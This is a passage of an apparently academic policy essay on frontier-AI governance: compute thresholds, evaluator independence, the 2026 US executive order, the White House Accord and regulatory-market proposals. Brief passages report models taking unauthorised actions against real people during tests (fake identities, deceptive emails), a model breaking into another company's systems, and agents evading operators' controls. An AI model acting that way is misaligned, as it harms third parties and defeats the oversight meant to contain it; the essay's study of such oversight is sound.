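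*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a rough measure that would include it, a weighted sum of logarithms:

score = w₁ × log(training compute) + w₂ × log(inference compute)

If training and inference compute are weighted equally, a model trained with 10^24 operations gets the same score as one trained with 10^26 if it uses 100 times as much compute to answer. This result depends entirely on the weights, and nobody has shown what they should be. Inference compute can also substitute for training compute only up to a point. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a GPT-4-level model could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, because extra compute stops helping until researchers find better ways to use it.

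The same paper points out another problem with counting inference compute in the law. Whether a model exceeded the threshold would depend on how someone used it as well as how a developer trained it. A model could be below the threshold when a teacher asked it to draft a quiz and above it when a laboratory let it work on a problem for a week. The developer could not know at release which duties applied.

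Critics have therefore weakened the case for using compute, but they haven't produced a replacement that works as early or as cheaply. Hooker would combine several measures in a risk index and adjust the threshold each year to catch a fixed percentage of new models. But officials can't measure performance until a model is finished, so performance measures give them no warning before training begins. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to govern inference and judged that the technology needed for 15 of them is already in commercial use, but that none would be adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. For now, the lack of an alternative is a fair reason to keep using compute, though not to keep either particular threshold.

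### What happens when the number stands still

A fixed threshold catches more models each year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, a little faster than Heim and Koessler's fourfold. At Epoch AI's rate, the 20 months that a developer would need to go from 10^25 to 10^26 shrink to

12 × log(10) ÷ log(5) ≈ 17 months.

A developer that reached the European threshold in December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the AI Act, would have reached the American one in about May 2025 and passed 10^27 operations by October 2026.

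Growth has been less regular than this. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, because refining a model after pre-training had become a better use of its money. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was more capable. The calculation of 17 months is best read as describing the industry-wide trend, and it can be wrong about any one company's next model.

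Companies behind the leaders also cross the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with more models added each year than the year before. An office that expected to examine a handful of models would then have to choose which of its legal duties to carry out properly.

Whether the number should go up or down depends on its purpose. If regulators want to keep watching the most advanced models, the threshold should rise with training compute. If they want to catch every model with a certain ability, it should fall, since better algorithms allow developers to reach that ability with less. Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year and, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After two years, a threshold that began at 10^25 should have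 become

- 10^25 × 5² = 2.5 × 10^26, to stay level with the leading models
- 10^25 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^24, to stay level with the ability

The two answers differ by a factor of 225. People who agree on the facts could still want to move the threshold in opposite directions, which is one reason it might stay where it is.

The AI Act's own definition supports the first answer, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. A threshold that matched the definition in 2023 now covers models well behind the frontier. To limit this problem, the Act lets providers try to rebut the presumption and lets the Commission designate a dangerous model below the threshold.

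### The proposals to raise the European figure

Erben and colleagues recommended that the Commission raise the threshold to 10^26. They thought that 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and that officials should focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year, or automatically keeping it at about a tenth of the largest known training run.

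A lobbying submission in the German parliament's register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, called for the same increase and asked the Commission to act before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. It also opposed counting the compute developers use to generate synthetic training data, arguing that much of the data never ends up in the final model and that nobody can isolate the part that does. A company with a model slightly above 10^25 could have gained from either change.

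*Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, which doesn't require a new law, when technical progress makes this necessary. But the figure was still 10^25 when Ansari reviewed the rules in September 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that the amendments to the Act that July did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models either.

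The Commission has left the European number alone, although the law that gives the number its force also requires the Commission to update it. A likely reason is that the Commission would have to defend any change but doesn't have to explain leaving the number as it is. Raising it would release some companies from duties they had already prepared for and invite the accusation that Brussels had given in to industry. Lowering it would bring in models that the AI Office might not have the staff to examine.

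Industry and the outside experts both wanted a higher threshold, and neither got it. If the Commission had raised the threshold, that alone would not have shown that it had given in to industry, because the experts wanted the same change.

### A small network or a convenient precedent

Some of the same people appear wherever compute thresholds come up. Lennart Heim, an author of two of the main papers in favour of them, also helped write the study for the Commission and co-wrote *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* with Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024). Jaime Sevilla, another author of the Commission study, directs Epoch AI, whose data nearly everyone in the debate uses. The study came out of a pool of 15 experts that the Joint Research Centre ran with the AI Office, and the pool also commented on the Commission's guidelines. According to the study, companies disclose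 so little about training that much of its guidance rests on limited data and informal conversations with their employees.

This is considerable insider influence over how Europe measures compute, but it is poor evidence that the network kept the numbers in place, because its members repeatedly said the numbers should change. Heim and Koessler called for updates in 2024. Sastry and colleagues conceded that progress in hardware and software would erode many forms of compute governance. Heim and his co-authors advised the Commission to change the European figure, but it stayed the same. The network did much to make training compute the standard measure, but after that the specific values no longer depended on the network.

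Employees of AI companies have argued on both sides of the debate over thresholds, so critics can be interested parties too. Hooker ran the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer, when she wrote her essay, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* drew on it to urge policymakers to replace static thresholds with dynamic ones.

In the American states, advocacy groups are the clearest personal link between the laws. In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, meaning they propose it to a legislator and help promote it. Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI, and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Encode also campaigned for the RAISE Act. Wiener wrote both California bills. Given this overlap, the texts were probably not each written from scratch.

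But the overlap can't show that these groups insisted on 10^26, and there is better evidence that lawmakers copied it. The executive order counted "integer or floating-point operations", and SB 53 uses the same phrase, while the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. Hochul defended her changes to the RAISE Act by saying that it built on California's framework and created a common benchmark for the leading technology states. That argument for consistency would have worked equally well for another number if California had chosen one. The experts Newsom consulted after his veto gave some independent support for using compute, reporting in June 2025 that training compute was the most attractive cost-based threshold but was best combined with others. This helps explain why California kept counting operations, though not why it kept 10^26.

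Proposals that have no law to copy tend to set different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements on AI. The four that specify thresholds would ban training above levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27, and three of those would regulate training starting at 10^22 or 10^25. Some of this variation reflects how much risk the authors would accept. But if the evidence supported a single number, experts starting from scratch should have chosen thresholds closer together.

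The most plausible account is that a fairly small group of experts made compute the standard measure, officials picked two round numbers, and later legislators kept them because familiar numbers were easier to defend than new ones. Evidence against this account would include a committee analysis or sponsor's memo showing that California seriously considered other values, or drafts showing that the same adviser restored 10^26 after someone else changed it.

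By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definition of a frontier model. These reviews will test how firmly the 10^26 threshold has settled. If the department recommends a higher figure, legislators will have to choose between following its advice and staying consistent with New York, which adopted 10^26 partly to match California.

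## Who writes the rules for evaluating frontier models

Officials can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, but someone still has to decide what to test for, how much effort to put into the tests, and which results should delay a release. Companies have a large say in these decisions, and outsiders usually need a developer's help to check its claims.

### Why evaluators depend on developers

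Anyone who wants to test an unreleased AI model has to ask its developer for access, whereas a laboratory that tests cars can buy one and crash it. The developer chooses which version the testers get, how long they can use it and what information comes with it.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a hospital's computer network. If the developer leaves the safety filters on, the model may refuse every request, and the evaluator can't tell whether it has the skill. With the filters off, the evaluator can measure the skill, but may still underestimate it if the developer allows only a few days of testing or withholds its best tools for running the model.

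The developer also knows how it trained the model. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memorization rather than ability. An evaluator can look for signs of this, but only the developer can search the data.

Developers also invented many of the tests. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) trace the red-teaming of frontier models to methods that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic developed internally, first with their own staff and later with outside groups. They object that corporate managers decide what counts as a good result, and argue that elected governments should set the goals. Jack Clark himself works for Anthropic, one of the developers whose role the paper criticizes.

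An evaluator that depends on a developer for access may still report honestly. But evaluators know that a developer that disliked a report could offer less access next time without giving a reason, so they might soften a sentence or drop a test without being asked. This kind of insider influence would leave almost no evidence, because no one would have requested the change.

### Access, publication and staff

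The American and British governments test models under voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has similar arrangements. Both are publicly funded, so an unhappy developer can threaten their access to its models but not their income.

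AISI can get much deeper access to models than the public has. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes cybersecurity tests in July 2026 for which the institute switched off key safety classifiers and connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on GitHub and sending deceptive emails. AISI disclosed this even though it embarrassed the institute and two developers whose cooperation it relies on.

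METR has less protection because it has neither public money nor official status. It does not charge developers for evaluations, which removes one source of pressure, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR published it. A developer may need to approve reports to protect trade secrets, but readers can't tell whether the company asked for changes. A short note listing the subjects of any deletions would help them without revealing a secret.

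Commercial testers also have a client to please. In 2023, Anthropic hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to study whether Anthropic's systems could speed up work on biological weapons, according to Hadfield and Clark. A tester's own mistakes can also complicate its role. In a more recent case, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a test whose environment the testing firm Irregular had misconfigured, Nolan reports. Irregular then stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. That may well be right, but Irregular was explaining a failure it was partly responsible for.

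Many of the people who run evaluations have worked for developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre it grew out of, both worked on alignment and evaluation at OpenAI. Christiano later became head of AI safety at the American institute, and Jade Leung moved from OpenAI to the British one. For years there were few other places to learn the work, so a ban on former employees would have excluded many of the best candidates. Having worked for a developer also doesn't show that someone favours the industry, since people sometimes leave a company because they distrust it. Their shared background is more likely to affect what evaluators look for, because people who learned the subject in the same few teams may agree too readily on which dangers deserve a test.

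CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also writes guidance. In October 2026 it issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or testing. They include notifying the government and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. CAISSI wrote the practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with feedback from members of a task group in a NIST consortium, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A consortium can supply expertise quickly, but outsiders can see who requested which changes only if its comments are public.

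NIST has also begun to address leaked test questions. In July 2026 it launched a programme that evaluates models on data it keeps from developers. Private test data make memorised answers much less likely, though the developer still decides whether to submit a model.

### The EU code of practice

The AI Office began work on the EU's code for general-purpose models in September 2024 with about 1,000 participants. It appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups to draft the text. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, and former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired the one on how companies govern risk internally. Schaake's vice-chairs were Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote two of the main papers in favour of compute thresholds, and Anka Reuel, lead author of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*.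 Members of the network behind compute governance therefore influenced the European evaluation rules too, this time by helping to draft them.

The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text in July 2025. Participants could comment on each draft and attend large online meetings. Providers of general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that this gave the providers privileged access, because civil society groups had to make their case in far more crowded meetings.

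The Commission maintained that the process was inclusive and open to everyone with an interest. The AI Act gave it some support, since Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers to "participate" in drawing up codes, while civil society, academics and other experts may "support the process". The providers also had to say whether they could carry out the proposed tests, which a consumer group could not do for them. That justifies technical sessions on how to run a test, but not private discussion of which risks the code should cover. Published minutes would have shown which of the two took place.

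The drafts changed in ways that helped each side. Early versions listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider, and the final code names four that all signatories must address:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
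- harmful manipulation

Civil society groups objected to the narrower list. A company that wanted fewer tests had reason to welcome it, but so did experts who thought the Act's systemic-risk rules should focus on catastrophes.

Industry groups argued that compulsory external testing went beyond the Act, but the final code requires it, with two exceptions. A signatory can avoid it if its model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be acceptable, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one. The second exception could become important if there are few qualified evaluators. Developers have some influence over how many there are, because evaluators gain experience only when developers give them access. The signatory also appoints the evaluator.

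More than two dozen companies signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Its refusal is some evidence that the workshops did not let the industry write its own rules, although companies that want different things can each get part of what they asked for.

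A critic would have to link a harmful change to a provider's request to show capture. The change to the discrimination clause is the best candidate. The published drafts show when the clause changed, but not why. Outside the public enquiry, people can't see even the timing of changes to a JTC 21 draft.

### The American order of June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, gave the job of judging models to security officials. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text. Section 3 gave the government 60 days to do two things. Officials had to create a benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could:

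- ask the government whether a model in development meets that definition
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access

The section rules out using it to create a mandatory licence or approval requirement.

The order directs officials to develop a classified benchmarking process and to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Nolan, writing in Fortune that August, reported only that the process "may be classified". As Nolan also reported, the decision belongs to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War. NIST, the agency with the most experience of public standard-setting, is involved only through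 the Secretary of Commerce, one of several officials the three lead departments must consult.

The order is also narrower than press coverage might suggest. Its benchmarks measure cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The 30-day period comes before release to the first trusted partners, who may have the model for some time before the public does.

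There is fairly good evidence that companies had a chance to influence Trump's executive order on government access to frontier models. Officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the order, and an early draft would have made the review of models mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By 21 May the review had become voluntary and could start as early as 90 days before public release. *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel et al., 2026) cites people who said industry officials had begun receiving details two days earlier. Trump dropped that draft, and the order he signed twelve days later allowed 30 days instead of 90.

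BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had wanted 14 days. BGR, a government-relations firm, is well placed to know, but it doesn't name the officials. The draft had set 90 days, and the final text reduced this to 30. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the result.

This is closer to a documented shift towards industry than anything in the history of the 2023 reporting rule, but it doesn't show capture. Trump had opposed burdensome AI rules long before May and might have cut the period anyway. It is also unclear whether the shorter period harmed the public. If the NSA can run its tests in three weeks, a 90-day wait would mainly have delayed useful products and security fixes, but if the tests need two months, the government will be judging models on incomplete results. Outsiders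 can't tell which is true because the answer depends on classified benchmarks.

### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies discussed it at the White House on 4 August, and Nolan reports that those present agreed to it. A single unnamed source said that only a handful of companies attended the briefing. The named participants make this plausible, but nobody has published a full list of attendees.

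Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people who were briefed on it. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, but one source told Nolan that it defines neither phrase. Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch. Officials then review them in a high-security environment where even the developer's own staff have limited access. The limit on staff access could be important because it would restrict a company's internal use of a model during the review, a period that most earlier proposals ignored.

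CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still secret a month later. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted it published. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had seen it.

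The strongest case for secrecy is that publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and might help attackers too. That case applies to the test questions and methods, but much less to the definition of a covered model. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points to export controls on encryption, under which the government for decades published the key length that triggered a duty but kept its assessment methods classified. The government could do the same for AI by publishing, say, a list of automated hacking abilities that trigger a review. Developers would then know whether they had to prepare, and Congress could judge whether the trigger was sensible.

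It is also doubtful that the arrangement is voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, cutting off public access. De Mooy puts the shutdown at 19 days. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

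The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually favors less regulation, told Nolan much the same. OpenAI may have agreed to the delay partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, though it may also have thought the request reasonable. Either way, a company that refused a review would be taking a risk not stated in the order.

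Capture theory is mainly about companies controlling officials, but here officials also had considerable control over companies. The arrangement still meets several tests of a closed network, because the participants are few, they decide who sees the rules, and each side has something the other needs. Developers bring models and expertise, and officials can let a launch go ahead. But the group doesn't look stable. A policy community is supposed to settle disputes quietly, and Anthropic has been in court against the Defense Department, which labelled it a supply-chain risk, while taking part in the same talks as its competitors.

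A closed network of this kind could lead officials to approve a dangerous model because they relied on its maker's account of the tests, or to hold back a safe one because its maker had annoyed the president. A published standard, with written reasons for each decision, would make both errors easier to detect. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would put oversight in a civilian-led framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan wants AI governance in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

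### The White House Accord

Less than two months after finishing the framework, the administration turned to checks that companies arrange themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and several other technology leaders attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The Accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

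Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor assesses only whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer decides to scan one in every thousand of its agents' sessions for signs of hacking. An auditor can confirm that the scan runs at that rate and report that the control works, even if so small a sample would miss most attacks. To say that the control is inadequate, the auditor needs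 a standard from outside the company.

For now, the companies will set that standard too. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings could raise antitrust problems, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. If independent experts and officials attended the meetings and the companies published the results, it would be harder to use the meetings to restrain competition or to agree on a weak standard.

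The lack of a standard is more serious because the companies will choose their auditors before settling what the auditors should check. On 3 December the White House met the signatories and announced that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies committed to minimum standards for their internal controls only by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have a board committee meet by the same date. A company could pick a firm whose methods already suit it, and that firm could then help define good practice for everyone.

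The Accord could still do some good. An auditor could discover that a monitoring system was switched off for a month, which would be important under any standard. A board that has received a written warning will also find it harder to claim ignorance after an accident. The text also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If that happens, legislators may start from whatever the six companies have agreed on, much as they started from the 10^26 threshold.

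### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark want governments to license outside checkers. They argue that existing approaches fail in one of two ways. The first, which they call a technical deficit, is that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules that keep up with AI. The second, a democratic deficit, arises when industry or standards bodies write the rules instead, because people whom voters can't remove then make decisions about values such as fairness.

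Hadfield and Clark propose a regulatory market. The government sets the result it wants and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Each developer must hire one of them, but may choose which and may switch. The private regulators compete on cost and convenience, but are not supposed to compete on leniency, because the government can revoke the licence of any that miss its target. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit will attract investment in better testing tools, which they think governments are badly placed to build.

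One proposed example is red-teaming for biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A public expert group would then judge license applicants against a general principle, such as whether their work gives high confidence that a model won't help non-state groups make dangerous toxins. The group would add specific measures as it learned which tests predict real danger. The tests could change every few months without new legislation, while the public goal stayed the same.

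This design addresses the main complaint about the Accord, since a public body would decide what counts as adequate. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that it does not remove the commercial pressure, because private regulators sell their services to the companies they regulate and so may help them cheat. They cite two cases in which the government failed to supervise the intermediaries that did the checking. Credit-rating agencies misjudged risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis, when they were shielded from liability for errors in their ratings and had no formal government oversight. Boeing's 737 MAX crashes followed years in which the American aviation regulator had too little money to supervise properly.

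A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows when cheating would pay. Suppose a private regulator has n clients who each pay a fee F. A strict report makes the client leave with probability q. If the regulator writes a lenient report instead, the government finds out with probability p and revokes the licence, which costs the regulator all its clients. Leniency pays if

q × F > p × n × F, or p < q ÷ n

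If a strict report has a 30 per cent chance of driving a client away, a checker with ten clients gains from leniency only if the chance of getting caught is below 3 per cent. That threshold rises to 15 per cent with two clients and 30 per cent with one. The calculation leaves out professional pride and lawsuits, which both favour honesty, but it shows why a checker with few clients needs much closer supervision.

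Auditors and regulators of frontier AI would have few clients. The Center for American Progress names three American companies with a clear lead, and only six signed the Accord. If three auditors shared those six equally, each would have two clients. Hadfield and Clark recognise that two or three developers are too few to support a competitive market, and suggest that regulators could operate worldwide to gain scale. They also suggest limiting each regulator's market share to preserve competition, but in a small market that limit would make each regulator more dependent on the clients it had.

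One of the main advantages of using private regulators is also weaker at the frontier. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators instead of, for example, 1,000 companies. That would substantially reduce the work of overseeing hiring software or medical devices. But with only six frontier companies, a government would have about as many regulators to watch as developers, and might do better to test the models itself. Hadfield and Clark's red-teaming example may therefore be one of the harder places to start.

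### State laws and embedded evaluators

California's SB 813 resembles a voluntary regulatory market. As introduced in 2025, the bill would let the state attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and withdraw approval from those that did the job badly. Certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage. This protection would give developers a reason to take part, but it would also make lenient certification more harmful, because injured people could lose part of their claim as well as the protection of a proper test.

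AB 1405, a more modest bill, proposed that auditors register with the state before carrying out AI audits required by state law, and that people be able to report an auditor's misconduct. Registration would make a dishonest auditor easier to trace, but it would not by itself stop a company from choosing the most lenient registered auditor. Crowell & Moring reports that new California laws signed in October 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors.

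Illinois has gone further in one respect, because its law, SB 315, requires safety audits. A developer there can't simply cancel an audit that is going badly. But audit laws usually let the audited company hire, pay and replace the auditor, and a developer with those powers would still have considerable leverage. Financial audits have the same problem, which American law addresses partly by having independent directors choose the auditor and requiring listed companies to disclose any change of auditor publicly. An AI law could copy both rules with little difficulty.

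In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch training as it happens and question the engineers, which would solve much of the access problem. But the promise is voluntary, so the company selects the evaluator and can end the arrangement. If the company also paid the evaluator, the evaluator would depend on it for income as well as information and workspace. American bank supervisors also place examiners inside large banks, but the government employs them and a bank can't remove them.

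The table compares five of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluations | Developer and METR, by agreement | METR's donors, with free access from developers | Either side |
| Review under the June 2026 order | Government | Government | Developer, at least in law |
| White House Accord | Developer | Developer | Developer |
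| SB 813, as introduced | Developer, from organisations the state approves | Developer | Developer; the state can also withdraw approval |
| Regulatory market | Developer, from regulators the government licenses | Developer | Developer can switch but not go without; the government can revoke a licence |

Developers can opt out of every arrangement except the regulatory market. The government review comes closest to being independent of developers in how evaluators are funded and chosen, but its standards are secret, so the public has to trust officials instead of auditors. A better design might combine features that already exist in separate arrangements. A public body could assign evaluators at random from a licensed list and pay them from a fee on all frontier developers. Developers could object to an evaluator only for a stated conflict of interest. Evaluators would still need access,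 which only a legal duty could guarantee.

### OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks

AI developers can influence evaluation without any rule or contract by deciding which tests deserve attention. In 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for two coding benchmarks after auditing them itself. The better known is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that AI companies used for years to compare their models. OpenAI had helped create it in 2024 by paying software developers to remove bad problems from an older academic set.

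In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These problems, about 82 in all, make up roughly one in six of the full benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a high score might show little about their ability to write new code.

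OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. A company that retires a benchmark removes a public comparison in which rivals may be ahead, and it can recommend a replacement that suits its own models. The audit was also more likely to find faults that made scores too low than faults that made them too high, because OpenAI examined problems that models failed. Faults that raise scores, such as tests that accept wrong answers, would mostly be among the problems that models passed.

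But the correction appears to have been sound. Anyone can inspect the faulty tests, and Epoch AI independently rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September. OpenAI was also admitting that a test it had helped build no longer worked. If it had kept quiet, buyers and officials would have been left relying on misleading scores.

The withdrawal was therefore both a competent correction and an exercise of insider influence. It was not capture, since no law depended on the benchmark and the public probably gained from knowing about its faults. The same decision would need more scrutiny if a regulator had written the benchmark into a rule, because a developer could then remove a legal test by declaring it broken. To prevent that, the regulator could have someone without a competing model repeat the audit, checking both the problems that models pass and those they fail.

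## What changes when there are many developers

Only six companies signed the White House Accord, and they plan to agree among themselves on what counts as good practice. Sixty companies would find it much harder to agree, because their products and budgets would differ and any company that expected to lose from a standard would have a reason to object publicly. On this reasoning, capture should become less likely as more companies develop advanced AI.

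### Why small groups organise more easily

Stigler borrowed part of this reasoning from Mancur Olson. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, studied benefits that nobody in a group can be kept from enjoying. A lenient clause in a standard is such a benefit. Applied to AI, the argument has five steps:

1. A lenient clause helps every company it covers, including those that did nothing to obtain it.
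2. A company will therefore pay to obtain the clause only if its own gain exceeds the cost.
3. Each company's gain is large in an industry of three and small in an industry of 300.
4. Companies with different products also want different clauses, so they find it harder to act together.
5. An industry with many varied developers should therefore have less influence over the rules, and capture should be less likely.

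To illustrate the second and third steps, suppose a clause is worth €60 million to the whole industry, and a company can obtain it by spending €0.5 million to send a full-time expert to the committee. A company will pay if its share of the gain is more than 0.5 ÷ 60, or about 0.8 per cent.

| Industry | Gain from the clause | Who would pay for an expert |
|---|---|---|
| 3 equal companies | €20 million each | Any of them |
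| 300 equal companies | €0.2 million each | None |
| 1 company with half the market, 299 small ones | €30 million for the large company, about €0.1 million for each small one | The large company |

The last industry also has 300 companies, but the committee hears from only one, a large company. That company gets its clause, and the other 299 benefit for free. Olson expected this, arguing that a group with one large member is more likely to get what it wants than a group of equals, and that the large member will bear more than its share of the cost.

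The result changes if the expert might fail. If sending one raises the chance of getting the clause by only ten percentage points, a company needs more than 8.3 per cent of the market to justify the cost. None of twenty equal companies would then send an expert, but a company with half the market still would.

If 300 small companies split the cost of the expert, each would pay less than €1,700 for a gain of €200,000. But each would rather let the others pay. Olson thought that associations often overcome this problem by offering members something that outsiders can't have. American doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journal and its help with malpractice suits, and the association's political power was a by-product. Many trade associations also have few members to persuade. Olson cites a count of 421 associations in the American metal products industry, of which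 153 had fewer than 20 members.

He also thought that a single industry may win on a question that matters mainly to that industry, but that business as a whole is too large a group to organise well on broad national questions. Developers may therefore have far more influence over how a rule counts training compute than over whether a country has an AI law.

The fourth step is open to doubt. Stigler (1974) argued in *Free Riders and Collective Action* that companies in one industry often have different interests, which gives many of them substantial reasons to take part. A company that makes diagnostic software can't rely on a chatbot company to defend the clause on medical data, so it may send its own expert. Variety among developers could therefore lead more companies to take part. They might expose one another's weak arguments, or each might quietly get the exception it wanted.

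### Whether concentrated industries lobby more

Studies of other industries give Olson's theory mixed support. *New Evidence for the Theory of Groups* (Drope and Hansen, 2009) found that concentrated American industries were more likely than competitive ones to have politically active associations. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Democracy for Sale* found that concentration was associated with more lobbying in the oil and gas, drug and internet industries. But the relationship was imperfect, three industries are a small sample, and the Project campaigns against monopolies.

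Other studies found no such pattern, or the opposite. Barber, Pierskalla and Weschle (2014) noted that most earlier research had found no effect of concentration on lobbying, and they found no evidence of one in surveys of companies in up to 74 countries. According to *Competition and Political Organization*, competitive American sectors with low concentration tend to lobby jointly through trade associations, even though free riding should be worst in these sectors.

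The studies can disagree partly because they measure different things, such as whether an association is active or whether companies lobby together. The kind of benefit companies want also matters. Espinosa, in *Market Concentration and Lobbying Expenditures*, found that less concentrated industries tend to lobby more heavily for benefits they can keep others from sharing. One of the 300 equal companies in the example would not spend €0.5 million on a clause that brought it €0.2 million, but it would spend that much on an exemption worth €1 million to itself alone. A crowded industry could therefore end up with a rule full of small exceptions that might each look harmless but could together leave little of the rule.

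### How many developers there are

The number of AI developers is growing, but the number of leading developers is growing much more slowly. BIS estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the lower European threshold by mid-2025, but one company may have trained several of them. More models will cross that threshold as training gets cheaper, even if their developers are years behind the leaders.

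The leading AI developer has changed over time, though often from one prominent company to another. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for most of a year on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024, and a Google model reached the top that August. All three companies were already talking to governments, so these changes brought no new companies into those talks. In 2026 the Center for American Progress still judged that only three American companies had a clear lead.

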